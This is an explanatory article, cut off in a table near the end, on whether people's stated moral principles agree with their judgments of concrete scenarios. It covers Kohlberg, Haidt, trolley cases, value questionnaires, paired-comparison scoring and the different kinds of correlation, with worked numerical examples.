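# Do stated moral preferences match responses to moral scenarios?

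## Two ways to ask about moral preferences

Psychologists, pollsters and, more recently, AI developers have two main ways to find out what people value morally. They can ask general questions, such as how wrong lying is or whether loyalty matters more than fairness. Or they can describe concrete cases, ask for a verdict on each, and infer the person's values from the verdicts. The two methods often give different pictures of the same person, although they should give similar ones.

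*The Role of Moral Commitments in Moral Judgment* (Lombrozo, 2009) used a question about lying that offers three positions: lying is never morally permissible, it is permissible if it will produce more good than bad, or it is obligatory if it will produce more good than bad. Suppose a woman ticks "never". A few pages later, she reads an invented story about a man who is hiding a neighbour from her violent husband. When the husband knocks, the man tells him that his wife has left town. The woman is asked whether this lie was permissible, and she says that of course it was.

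### From principle to conduct

A researcher could question or observe this woman at four points:

1. She endorses a general principle ("never lie"). This is a *stated preference*: what a person says they value, or which moral principle they endorse, when someone asks in general terms.
2. She judges a described act: the man at the door did nothing wrong.
3. She says what she would do herself if she were standing at that door.
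4. She acts, on an evening when a real husband knocks and a mistake has a real cost.

Her judgment of the man's lie and her guess about her own behaviour are both *scenario responses*, because each concerns one concrete described case. If a researcher infers from the pattern of her responses to many scenarios how much honesty counts for her, the result is a *revealed preference*.

People's judgment of an act can differ from their prediction of whether they would do it, even within a single story. The best-known example is the Heinz dilemma, which the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg put to children and adults. A woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist charges $2,000 for a drug that might save her, ten times what it costs him to make. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half, and the druggist refuses to lower the price or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. *Indoctrination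 Versus Relativity in Value Education* (Kohlberg, 1971) reports a survey of a representative sample of American adults in which 75% called the theft wrong, though most said they might do it. One high-school senior told Kohlberg that he would steal the drug but could not say whether stealing it was right. In studies of moral preferences, the same people may therefore answer differently depending on whether they are asked if the theft is wrong or if they would commit it.

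Asking whether stated moral preferences match responses to scenarios means comparing the general principles people endorse with their judgments or imagined choices in particular cases. Real conduct is a check on both. Stated principles and scenario responses can agree with each other and still be wrong about what a person does, and where they disagree, conduct may show which to trust. *Moral Values, Behaviour, and the Self* (van den Berg, 2023) describes the steps from a general value to an act. A person has to notice that the value bears on the situation, reach a judgment, form an intention and then carry it out, and circumstances can interfere at every step. A written scenario removes much of the need to notice, because the researcher has already picked out the moral issue.

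### What a correlation says

One woman's contradiction proves little, because she may have taken "lying" in the questionnaire to mean the ordinary self-serving kind. To find out whether the two methods agree in general, researchers give both to many people and compute a correlation coefficient, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If people's condemnation of lies in stories rises in exact proportion to their condemnation of lying in general, *r* is 1. If the general score doesn't help predict the story score, *r* is 0. A negative value means people high on one measure tend to be low on the other.

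To see what the values in between amount to, pick two people at random and note which of them condemns lying more strongly in general. How often is that same person also the harsher judge of the stories? Guessing by coin toss would be right 50 times in 100. For scores that follow the usual bell curve, the figures are these:

| Correlation | Same person higher on both measures | Appearance on a graph of the two scores |
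|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | about 56 pairs in 100 | a round cloud with a barely visible tilt |
| 0.4 | about 63 pairs in 100 | a loose cloud that clearly slopes |
| 0.8 | about 80 pairs in 100 | a narrow band with some stragglers |

A correlation of 0.2 can be too strong to be explained by chance and still be nearly useless for predicting what a particular person will say. Even with a correlation of 0.8, one pair in five is in the wrong order.

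A correlation also ignores differences in overall level. If everybody were exactly two points more lenient about lies in stories than about lying in general, everybody would be inconsistent in the way the woman was. The correlation would still be 1, because the order of the people and the distances between them would not change. A high correlation therefore means that the two methods rank people similarly, which can happen even when people don't apply their principles strictly.

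If the two scores both reflect how much a person cares about honesty, they should correlate, because caring more should raise both. Psychologists call this agreement *convergent validity*. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959), the classic account, places it on a scale with reliability, which is how far a measure gives the same result when repeated or when its items are compared with one another. Both are agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait, but the methods are as similar as possible for reliability and as different as possible for validity. It is therefore much easier for a questionnaire to agree with itself a week later than with responses to a set of stories.

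Campbell and Fiske warned that the evidence for most tests was poorer than psychologists would have expected. In one of their examples, researchers in the 1930s had measured schoolchildren's honesty by their classmates' ratings and by a word-association test. The two honesty scores correlated at only 0.12, while the classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of courtesy. The low correlation was partly due to the word-association test, whose honesty score had a reliability of only 0.38, which limits how strongly it can correlate with anything. But when two measures share a format, as the classmates' ratings did, some of their agreement may come from the format. If the principles and the stories both use a six-point scale, a person who tends to choose high numbers will look consistent whatever they value.

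An *inter-validation correlation* is the correlation between two measures of the same preferences, each used to check the other. A bathroom scale can be tested against a certified weight, but there is no such standard for how much a person values honesty, so neither measure can be treated as the true one. When statements and scenario responses disagree, the questionnaire may be poor, the scenarios may be poor, or the two may be good measures of different things.

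### Kohlberg and Haidt

Psychologists have disagreed about how much agreement to expect, because they disagree about where moral judgments come from.

Kohlberg, whose work dominated the field in the 1970s and 1980s, held that people judge a case by reasoning about it with principles they can state. He and his colleagues gave dilemmas like Heinz's to 75 American boys, starting in early adolescence, and sorted their reasoning into six stages. At the lowest stage, right means whatever avoids punishment. The middle stages are based on the approval of others and respect for law and order, and the highest is based on universal principles of justice. If Kohlberg is right, people's stated principles should match their judgments, because the principles produce the judgments.

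Kohlberg distinguished rules, such as "do not lie", from principles, which are ways of settling competing claims that one would want everyone to use in every situation. He held that rules, unlike principles, have exceptions, so dishonesty to save a life is right because a claim to life comes before a claim to property. He also thought little of lists of virtues, since someone may believe that cheating is very bad and still cheat. He argued that a grasp of justice does predict conduct. In one study of a hundred sixth-graders, 75% of the children below the principled stages cheated on experimental tests, compared with 20% of those who had reached them. Most of the children were below those stages, so the 20% comes from the smaller group. His theory therefore predicts that responses to scenarios will closely match principles of the right kind, and will match stated rules or virtues much less.

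Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, argued that moral judgments come from quick intuitions and that reasoning follows, mostly to persuade other people. He compared the person making a judgment more to a lawyer building a case than to a judge looking for the truth. His leading example is a story about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, keep it secret and come to no harm. Most people condemn them at once and then look for reasons. They mention birth defects and emotional damage, remember that the story rules these out, and end up saying that they just know it is wrong. In related work on offensive but harmless acts, people's feelings about an act predicted their verdicts better than their claims about its harm did. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative, not as established fact, and allowed that some people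 do reason their way to a verdict, though he thought this was rare.

If Haidt is right, the principles people endorse on a questionnaire need not have much to do with how they judge a story, and a low correlation would be no surprise. A high correlation would not settle whether Kohlberg or Haidt is right. Haidt discusses a finding that people who believe life begins at conception tend to oppose abortion. The belief may cause the opposition, but a gut feeling against abortion may equally well cause the belief. In the same way, people could base their general principles on their own reactions to cases, and the two would match even though no principle had guided a judgment. A low correlation is harder for Kohlberg to explain than a high one is for Haidt, provided that the measures are sound and the principles are of the kind Kohlberg had in mind.

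Most researchers have since adopted a hybrid of the two views, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science*. In this hybrid, people make many everyday judgments quickly but can reason their way to new ones when a case is hard or an argument is good. The article also notes that Haidt later softened his position. Lombrozo's experiment, which found correlations between 0.17 and 0.36, fits a view of this sort.

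### The trolley cases

Much of the research uses a pair of stories in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Foot's *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) introduced the trolley to philosophy, with the driver making the decision. Thomson's *The Trolley Problem* (1985) gave the choice to bystanders instead, in the two versions that psychologists later adopted. In the *switch* case, a passer-by can throw a switch to send the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the *footbridge* case, the passer-by is on a bridge over the track and can save the five only by pushing off a very large man, whose body would stop the trolley.

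In both cases, acting kills one person and saves five, so the pair is useful for separating two families of moral theory. *Consequentialists* judge acts by their results. A straightforward consequentialist should approve of acting in both cases, since one death is better than five. *Deontologists* judge acts by rules, rights or obligations, and can treat the cases differently. Under the doctrine of double effect, for example, it may be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. The death on the side track is a side effect, since the five would still live if that person were absent, whereas the large man's death is the means of saving them. Thomson offered another reason, that turning a trolley does not in itself violate anyone's rights, while shoving a man off a bridge does.

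Most people judge the switch and footbridge cases differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected answers from 70,000 visitors to a website and found that, averaging over countries, 81% chose to act in the switch case and 51% in the footbridge case. The switch case had the higher percentage in every country. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the visitors chose to take part and the researchers estimate that a third were young, college-educated men. Thomson wrote in 1985 that everyone she had asked said it was wrong to push in the footbridge case.

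Percentages like these describe how people respond to the scenarios, but not whether those who respond like consequentialists also endorse consequentialist principles. Finding that out requires both measures from the same people. Labeling the responses also takes care, because a person who says that results are what count but refuses to push may be inconsistent, or may regard a world in which bystanders push strangers off bridges as a bad result.

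### Who needs the answer

Survey researchers rely heavily on general questions because they are short and suit any topic. Van den Berg lists studies that use general value questionnaires to explain charitable giving, behaviour at work and compliance with Covid-19 rules. If people's answers to general questions barely match what they say about concrete cases, a policymaker who uses such a survey to predict how citizens will judge a particular measure may be badly misled.

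Ethicists face this problem when they test principles against cases. Thomson, for example, attributes to Foot the principle that killing one person is worse than letting five die. But a bystander who throws the switch kills one person instead of letting five die, and Thomson judges this permissible. She therefore rejects the principle, which gives the verdict on the case authority over the general statement. Someone who suspects that such verdicts are passing gut reactions could instead reject the verdict and keep the principle.

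For people who build AI systems, this is a question of *value elicitation*, which means finding out what people value so that a decision or a system can follow it. The Moral Machine, the website that Awad and colleagues used, existed mainly to explore the ethics of self-driving cars, and it used only scenarios. A builder could instead ask people which principles a machine should obey. A system that followed the woman's questionnaire answers would tell the husband the truth or stay silent, but one that followed her verdict on the story would lie to him. If the two sources had a correlation of 0.8, a system would usually get a similar picture of who cares most about honesty from either one. At 0.2, the pictures would have little in common, and the builder's choice of question would determine much of what people's values were supposed to determine.

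## How statements and scenario responses are scored

To compare what people say they value with how they respond to scenarios, researchers have to turn both into numbers, usually one score per value. They can score each in several ways, and their choice affects how well the two sets of scores can agree.

### Questionnaires about values

Many psychologists measure stated moral preferences with the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008). It is based on moral foundations theory, which Haidt helped to develop and which sorts moral intuitions into five "foundations": care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

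The MFQ has two parts. In the relevance part, people rate how much different considerations matter when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 ("not at all relevant") to 5 ("extremely relevant"). One care item is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the agreement part, they rate general statements from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). One care item in this part is "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue." Each foundation has three items in each part, so a person's score for a foundation is the sum of six answers and ranges from 0 to 30. Two extra questions help identify people who are not paying attention. For example, someone who rates whether a person was good at math as extremely relevant to right and wrong is probably not reading the items.

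The agreement items are mostly general statements too, as *Moral foundations theory and the narrative self* points out. Researchers often call them "judgment" items, which makes them sound like scenario responses, but the closest the MFQ comes to a scenario is an item about whether the respondent, as a soldier, would obey an order they disagreed with. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed the answers of 464,229 people and found that a statistical model of the MFQ fitted much better when it allowed for the difference between relevance and agreement items. Part of a care score therefore comes from the type of question rather than from care.

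The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values less directly, without having to use the word "value". The psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who developed it, argues that people everywhere recognise ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), benevolence (concern for people close to oneself), tradition, conformity and security. The list covers much more than morality, since few people would call a taste for excitement a moral value. The version most relevant here, the PVQ-40, consists of 40 short portraits of people. Schwartz (2003), in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of someone who wants to be rich and own expensive things, which represents power. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very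 much like me", and their raw score for a value is their average rating of its portraits. Schwartz (2021), in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction*, explains that this method assumes only that people can recognise their values in somebody else, whereas rating abstract words such as "equality" assumes that they have already put their values into words.

Researchers usually then *centre* the raw scores by subtracting each person's average answer over all the portraits. Suppose one person averages 5.5 on benevolence, 4 on power and 5 overall, while another averages 3.5, 2 and 3. After centring, both have +0.5 for benevolence and −1 for power. Schwartz recommends this because some people give high marks to nearly everything, and because he thinks conduct depends on trade-offs between values and therefore on their relative importance.

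Centring also discards information, and Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, doubt that all of it is noise. A person who rates every value highly may just tend to give high ratings, but may also be guided by values more than other people are. In five samples, the largest dimension on which people differed accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation in their scores and was almost identical to their average rating, which centring removes. Centring can also change correlations substantially. In a meta-analysis that Borg and Bardi discuss, valuing power correlated at −0.57 with having an agreeable personality when the ratings were centred, and at −0.25 when they were not.

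A third approach is to ask people directly for *weights*, or how much each consideration counts in their choices. A researcher might ask them to divide 100 points among the considerations in a rescue dilemma, such as how many people each option saves and how old those people are. Someone who gives 60 points to numbers and 40 to age has stated how much more numbers matter, which a ranking would not show. The answer is still hard to interpret unless the question specifies how widely the options differ on each consideration. Age may deserve 40 points if the choice is between a child and a pensioner, but hardly any if it is between people aged 30 and 35.

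### Ratings and rankings

A rating scale lets a person rate every value highly. Someone can score 30 points each for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), and a researcher couldn't tell from those scores which value the person would put first when they conflict. This problem is common because people approve of most values.

Rankings prevent people from scoring every value highly. The sociologist Melvin Kohn, who studied what parents want for their children, gave parents a list of 13 qualities such as honesty, good manners and obedience. *The Measurement of Values for Children* describes how parents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. The top quality scores 5, the other two favourites 4, the seven that weren't picked 3, the two less important ones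 2, and the least important 1. Every parent's scores add up to 39, so a parent can't score honesty higher without scoring something else lower.

Rankings tend to produce negative correlations between values, because ranking one value higher means ranking another lower, while ratings tend to produce positive correlations, because some people rate everything high and others don't. If a study using ratings finds that parents who value honesty also value obedience, the correlation may reflect what those parents value or only how they use the response scale.

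Krosnick and Alwin (1988), in *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, tested whether ratings and rankings give different results because some people avoid hard choices by rating everything as equally and highly desirable. When they removed these respondents, the results from ratings looked much like those from rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better method, but Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings and the measurement of values*, presented evidence that ratings are more valid. One argument for ratings is that a person may value honesty and kindness equally, and a ranking forces them to report a difference that does not exist. Rankings also take about three times as long, according to an estimate cited in *The Measurement of Values for Children*.

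In that review, ratings and rankings put values in much the same order when averaged over many people. For a single person, the two orders are often much less alike, mainly because ratings allow ties. This may be the review's most important finding for studies that compare statements with scenario responses, because two ways of asking the same general question can give different results for an individual even when no scenario is involved.

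A compromise is to have people compare two values at a time. *Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) describes a survey experiment on the values of liberal democracy in which such comparisons took longer than ratings with the same wording but gave more reliable and more valid scores. Paired comparison is also one of the main methods used with scenarios.

### Rating single cases and choosing between options

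The simplest way to score scenario responses is to describe one act at a time and have people rate how wrong it is. The Moral Foundations Vignettes (MFV), a standard set of such cases, contain 132 descriptions of 14 to 17 words each. Nearly all show somebody violating one foundation, and the rest show odd but harmless acts, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. In one care vignette, a girl tells a boy that his older brother is much more attractive than he is. The set covers the MFQ's five foundations and a sixth, liberty. Respondents rate each act on a five-point scale from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong", and their average over the care vignettes is their care score.

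As with the MFQ, someone who tends to choose high numbers gets high scores on every foundation, so the two measures can agree for that reason alone. Centring both sets of scores removes that source of agreement, but it has the drawback that Borg and Bardi describe.

A researcher can avoid the rating scale by offering a choice between options that each stand for a value. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) started from 3,000 Reddit posts by people seeking advice. For each post, they had two language models each write ten possible actions, one for each of Schwartz's ten values. They divided the 20 actions into five questions with four options, with no value appearing twice in a question. The questions are *forced choices*, meaning that respondents must pick one option and cannot answer "it depends".

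The score for a value is the percentage of all questions in which the person picked it, minus 10. Guessing would produce a share of 10%, because each value is on offer in two of every five questions and a guesser would pick it in a quarter of those. Someone who picks the benevolent option in 24 of 107 questions has a share of about 22% and a score of about +12. If they picked it every time it was available, their share would be 40% and their score +30. The ten scores add up to zero, so they show only how important each value is relative to the others. Centred PVQ-40 scores also show relative importance, which makes them suitable for comparison, and Huang and colleagues use them.

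The share of wins counts every win equally. If the benevolent option is usually paired with power or hedonism, it may win often because those are weak alternatives. A better score would account for the alternatives each option was paired with.

### From comparisons to severities

The usual tool for this is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the results of many paired comparisons into positions on one scale. Suppose people see two cases and pick the one that is morally worse. The model assigns every case a number, its severity, such that

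log-odds that people pick case *j* over case *k* as worse = severity of *j* − severity of *k*

The odds are the number of people who pick *j* divided by the number who pick *k*, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If 60 people pick *j* and 30 pick *k*, the odds are 2 and the log-odds are 0.69. If equal numbers pick each, the odds are 1 and the log-odds are 0, so the two cases have the same severity. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the steps between cases can be added along a scale.

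In this invented example, the two care cases are a man leaving his dog out in the rain as a punishment ("dog") and a girl insulting a boy's looks ("insult"). The two fairness cases are a student cheating on a test ("test") and an employee lying about how many days off he has taken ("days off"). Ninety people judge each pair.

| Pair | Picked the first as worse | Picked the second as worse | Odds | Log-odds |
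|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog, test | 60 | 30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| test, insult | 60 | 30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| insult, days off | 60 | 30 | 2 | 0.69 |
| dog, insult | 72 | 18 | 4 | 1.39 |
| test, days off | 72 | 18 | 4 | 1.39 |
| dog, days off | 80 | 10 | 8 | 2.08 |

Only differences in severity matter, so the researcher can set the mildest case, days off, to 0. The insult is then at 0.69, the test at 1.39 and the dog at 2.08. The differences between these four numbers give the log-odds in all six rows. For example, the log-odds for the dog and the insult is 2.08 − 0.69 = 1.39.

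The researcher scores each value by averaging the severities of its cases. Care gets (2.08 + 0.69) / 2, or 1.39, and fairness gets (1.39 + 0) / 2, or 0.69. The difference of 0.69 means that people comparing a typical care case with a typical fairness case would call the care case worse by two to one.

Real counts never fit this neatly, so a computer searches for the severities that make the observed choices most probable. If some respondents answer that two cases are about equally bad, an extended version of the model treats that answer as a middle category between the two verdicts. A bigger problem is that the model assumes one scale is enough. People might call the dog case worse than the test, the test worse than the insult, and the insult worse than the dog case, perhaps because comparing a child with an animal makes them think about different things. No set of severities can reproduce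 this circle, so the model averages the conflicting judgments and its scores don't show the conflict.

The severities in the example also describe 90 people together. To find out whether the people who state a value most strongly also favour it in scenarios, a researcher needs separate severities for each person, which requires many comparisons from each. When each respondent sees only half a dozen pairs, as often happens in surveys, the model can compare groups, such as liberals and conservatives, but provides very little information about any individual.

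### Regression weights and Elo ratings

The Bradley-Terry model gives each case one number without explaining where it comes from. Researchers who want to know what made people choose as they did can build the cases out of features and vary these systematically. In a rescue dilemma, for instance, the two groups might differ in size and in whether they are children or adults. A *logistic regression* then estimates a weight for each feature:

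log-odds of saving group A = (weight of numbers × difference in numbers) + (weight of age × difference in age)

Suppose a person's choices give a weight of 0.4 to each additional life and 0.8 to a group being children rather than adults. Group A has three adults and group B has two children. Group A's extra life adds 0.4 to the log-odds of saving it, but the other group being children subtracts 0.8. The log-odds are therefore −0.4, which means the person has about a 40% chance of saving the adults. With these weights, being children counts as much as two additional lives. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case of this regression in which each case has its own weight, rather than each feature.

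The regression can separate two features only if they vary independently. If the larger group always consisted of adults, nobody could tell a preference for saving more people from a preference for saving adults. The regression also estimates weights only for the features the researcher included.

To compare such weights with the points that people assign directly, the researcher has to convert both to the same scale, and the result depends on how much the groups can differ. If they differ by at most three lives, the number of lives can contribute up to 1.2 to the log-odds and age up to 0.8. That is a split of 60 to 40, which matches what the person with the 100 points reported. If the groups could differ by as many as ten lives, the maximum contributions would be 4 and 0.8, or 83 to 17. The person's stated weights would then look wrong, even though their underlying weights had not changed.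 A fair comparison requires the question about points to describe the same range of cases as the scenarios.

*Elo ratings*, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised to rank chess players, serve a similar purpose to the Bradley-Terry model and are updated after each win or loss. When a person picks an option that stands for honesty over one that stands for loyalty, honesty wins a match. All values start with the same rating, say 1,500. After each match, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move if the win was unexpected. With a common setting, a match between two values at 1,500 leaves the winner at 1,516 and the loser at 1,484. If a value at 1,700 beats one at 1,500, it gains only about 8 points because the formula gave it a 76% chance of winning. If it loses, it drops by about 24.

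Elo's formula for the expected result is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units, with a 400-point gap between ratings standing for odds of ten to one. Elo ratings change after every choice, which is convenient when new choices keep arriving, but the final ratings depend partly on the order of the choices and on how many points are at stake in each. If all the choices are already in, it generally makes sense to fit the Bradley-Terry model to them at once.

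### Assigning cases to values

All of these methods rely on judgment, rather than a formula, to decide which value each case or option represents. If the case of the cheating student does not belong under fairness, the fairness score in the example is wrong, even if the model estimated the severities well.

Schwartz gives the example of going to church, which for a given person may express tradition, conformity, security and benevolence all at once, at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. He calls it hazardous to infer people's basic values from their opinions on specific matters, because several values may lie behind any one opinion. The same applies to scenarios. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* used 61 descriptions of behaviour, each written as a model violation of a single foundation or rule of civility, although the researchers accept that an immoral act can violate several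 foundations at once.

Test builders check their assignments by asking other people. For the MFV, about 30 people judged each vignette and chose the main reason why the act was wrong. A vignette passed if at least 60% chose the intended foundation and fewer than 20% agreed on any particular other one, so up to two people in five could have seen it differently. A larger group then rated how wrong all the acts were, and some vignettes were rated more like violations of a different foundation than the intended one. For example, several fairness vignettes in which children or students deceived an adult in charge were rated more like violations of authority. Only 90 of the 132 vignettes passed both checks. Under the official key, a respondent who condemns cheating on a test because it defies the teacher is still scored as caring about fairness.

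Huang and colleagues asked two experts to find the option that matched a given value in each of 50 sampled questions, and the experts chose the intended one 91.3% of the time. This suggests that the options express their intended values, but they could also express others. If the most benevolent of the four options is also the safest, a person who picks it for safety will still raise their benevolence score.

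One alternative is to rate each item on every foundation instead of assigning it to just one. Crone, Bode and colleagues (2018), in *The Socio-Moral Image Database (SMID)*, collected ratings of 2,941 photographs, including how relevant each was to each of the five foundations. A researcher can enter all five relevance ratings as features in a regression, so that a picture can count partly towards care and partly towards authority. This still assumes that the categories are sound, and *Is Purity a Distinct and Homogeneous Domain in Moral Psychology?* gives reason to doubt that for purity. Participants rated violations of personal autonomy as more disgusting, and as more of a stain on the soul, than violations of purity, although disgust and taint are supposed to set purity apart.

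Even correctly assigned cases can differ in severity for reasons that have little to do with the value they violate. Murder and a rude remark both violate care. In British and American surveys that had people compare 74 of the vignettes, the foundation accounted for only about a third of the differences in severity. In the invented example, care scored 1.39 and fairness 0.69. Replacing the dog case with a care case as mild as the lie about days off lowers care to 0.35, below fairness, although nobody's values have changed. Using many cases per value makes one unusually severe or mild case less likely to matter, but nobody has a complete list of possible violations to sample fairly. Comparing people with each other is safer than comparing values, because everyone faces the same cases.

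The labels can also hide a mismatch between the statements and the scenarios. On the MFQ, fairness includes equality, and one item states that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing. The fairness vignettes in the MFV are about cheating and free-riding, and inequality was deliberately left out. *The impact of shared sense of agency and moral dispositions* describes a later version of the questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which has separate scales for equality and for proportionality, the idea that people should get what they deserve. With the original MFQ, someone who cares a great deal about inherited wealth and very little about a false record of days off can score high on stated fairness and low on fairness in the vignettes without being inconsistent.

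## How the correlation is computed

Once every value has a stated score and a scenario score, a researcher has to choose a correlation formula and decide whether to correlate across people or across values. The choice of formula usually makes a modest difference, but switching between correlating across people and across values can change the result from perfect agreement to perfect disagreement.

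### Pearson's r and Spearman's rho

Suppose a respondent named Ruth rates the importance of care at 6, fairness at 5, loyalty at 4, authority at 3 and purity at 2. She then answers scenarios in which each option stands for one of these values. She picks the care option 30% of the time, fairness 15%, loyalty 25%, authority 10% and purity 20%.

The standard coefficient is *Pearson's r*:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

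Here *x* is Ruth's rating of a value and *y* is that value's share of her choices. Her mean rating is x̄ = 4, the mean share is ȳ = 0.20, and Σ is the sum over the five values.

| Value | Rating | Rating − mean | Share | Share − mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | +2 | 0.30 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Fairness | 5 | +1 | 0.15 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Loyalty | 4 | 0 | 0.25 | +0.05 | 0 |
| Authority | 3 | −1 | 0.10 | −0.10 | +0.10 |
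| Purity | 2 | −2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The products add up to 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 10 for the ratings and 0.025 for the shares, and the square root of 10 × 0.025 is 0.5. So *r* is 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. Care and authority raise *r*, while fairness lowers it. Ruth rates care above her average and picks it more than average, and she rates authority below her average and picks it less than average.

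The formula uses only distances from the mean and divides by their overall size, so *r* does not change when a researcher adds the same number to all five scores or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Ratings out of six can therefore be correlated with percentages without rescaling, and the 10% chance baseline that Huang and colleagues subtract from every share does not affect *r*. A baseline matters only if it differs between values. If the scenarios offered care options twice as often as loyalty options, random guessing would seem to favour care, and the researcher would have to compare each share with what guessing would produce for that value.

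*Spearman's rho*, written ρ, is Pearson's *r* applied to ranks. If there are no ties, a shortcut gives the same answer:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's two ranks. Ruth's ratings put the five values in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and her choices put them in the order 1, 4, 2, 5, 3. The differences are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 2, and their squares add up to 10. So ρ is 1 − 60/120, which is again 0.5.

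The two coefficients can differ. If Ruth had picked care 66% of the time, fairness 8%, loyalty 12%, authority 4% and purity 10%, the ranks would be the same and ρ would still be 0.5. But *r* would rise to 0.71, because her strong preference for care would dominate the sum. Spearman's ρ is the safer choice when nobody knows whether the step from 5 to 6 on a rating scale is as large as the step from 2 to 3. However, because it uses only ranks, a gap of one percentage point between two shares can count as much as a gap of fifty.

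How researchers handle ties in a ranking can greatly change the correlation. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) computed ρ between language models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values. At first, the models had to choose one of two values every time. The researchers then let them answer the general questions with "equal" or "depends", and left those answers out of the ranking. For one model, this raised ρ from about 0.2 to about 0.7, even though its choices in the scenarios were the same.

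The correlation is undefined for a person who gives every value the same rating, because the formula then requires dividing by zero. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) score such cases as zero in *Strangers to Themselves*, a study of whether language models can predict their own behaviour. Other researchers might drop them. If 20 people in 100 give flat ratings and the other 80 have an average correlation of 0.5, scoring the flat ratings as zero gives an overall average of 0.4, while dropping them gives 0.5.

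### Three different correlations

A study's data form two grids, one for stated preferences and one for scenario responses, with a row for each person and a column for each moral value. Researchers can correlate the grids in three ways, and they often report the result under the same name whichever one they use.

The *between-person correlation* uses one column from each grid. It measures whether people who state a value more strongly also favour it more in scenarios. The *profile correlation* uses one row from each grid to measure whether the values a person states most strongly are the ones they favour most in scenarios. Ruth's 0.5 is a profile correlation. For a *correlation of group averages*, the researcher averages every column in both grids and then correlates the two rows of averages.

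Persons A, B and C, also invented, have these scores for care, fairness and loyalty, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Person | Stated | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 6, 2 | 8, 4, 0 |
| B | 9, 5, 1 | 9, 5, 1 |
| C | 8, 4, 0 | 10, 6, 2 |
| Average | 9, 5, 1 | 9, 5, 1 |

All three people put care first and loyalty last on both measures, with the same gaps between values, so every profile correlation is 1. The correlation of group averages is also 1. But on each of the three values, A has the highest stated score and the lowest scenario score, and the reverse is true of C, so every between-person correlation is −1.

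Conversely, if the scenario scores were (2, 6, 10) for A, (1, 5, 9) for B and (0, 4, 8) for C, every between-person correlation would be 1 and every profile correlation would be −1.

In the table, A, B and C differ only in their overall level. If A simply likes high numbers on questionnaires, the −1 reflects how A uses the scale rather than A's values. Centring would remove this effect, but it would also make the three people identical, leaving no differences between them to correlate. Their profile correlations would not change.

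Group averages can hide even more of the mismatch between people's stated scores and their scenario scores. Suppose D's stated scores are (5, 1, 3) and D's scenario scores are (3, 5, 1), while E has the same two sets of scores, swapped. Each has a profile correlation of −0.5, but the averages are (4, 3, 2) on both measures, so they correlate perfectly. A study that reported only the averages would make two inconsistent people look perfectly consistent. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, argue for estimating each person's weights separately because individual errors tend to cancel out in an average. The correlation of 0.41 that Huang and colleagues report for people appears to be one of group averages.

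A pollster needs the between-person correlation to find out whether voters who say they value loyalty will judge a deserter more harshly than other voters do. Someone designing a system to settle conflicts between Ruth's own values needs her profile correlation. A government that wants one policy for everyone might find group averages sufficient, as long as it doesn't treat them as evidence about any particular citizen.

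### Profiles that most people share

People's values are similar enough to inflate profile correlations. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared the average importance of Schwartz's ten values in samples from 13 nations. Benevolence ranked highest overall and power lowest. On average, a nation's profile correlated at 0.92 with the average profile of the other nations. Samples of schoolteachers from 56 nations and of students from 54 gave similar results, though the agreement was weaker in the African samples. These correlations compare group averages, and individuals are much less alike. Among the 47 people whom Huang and colleagues analysed, correlations between two people's profiles ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

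Still, if most people rate care above purity and most also favour care in scenarios, Ruth's statements will correlate to some extent with her own choices and with a stranger's, whatever she is like. A simple check is to correlate each person's statements with other people's scenario responses. If the result is as high as with their own responses, the statements show nothing particular to the person who made them. Blandfort and Pawar ran a related check on language models. A model's behaviour had a correlation of 0.53 with the average behaviour of other models and 0.04 with its own description of what it would do.

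The usual correction is to subtract the average profile from each person's profile, separately for the statements and the scenario responses, and then correlate what remains. With invented averages, Ruth's scores become:

| Value | Ruth's rating | Average rating | Difference | Ruth's share | Average share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 6 | 5.5 | +0.5 | 0.30 | 0.28 | +0.02 |
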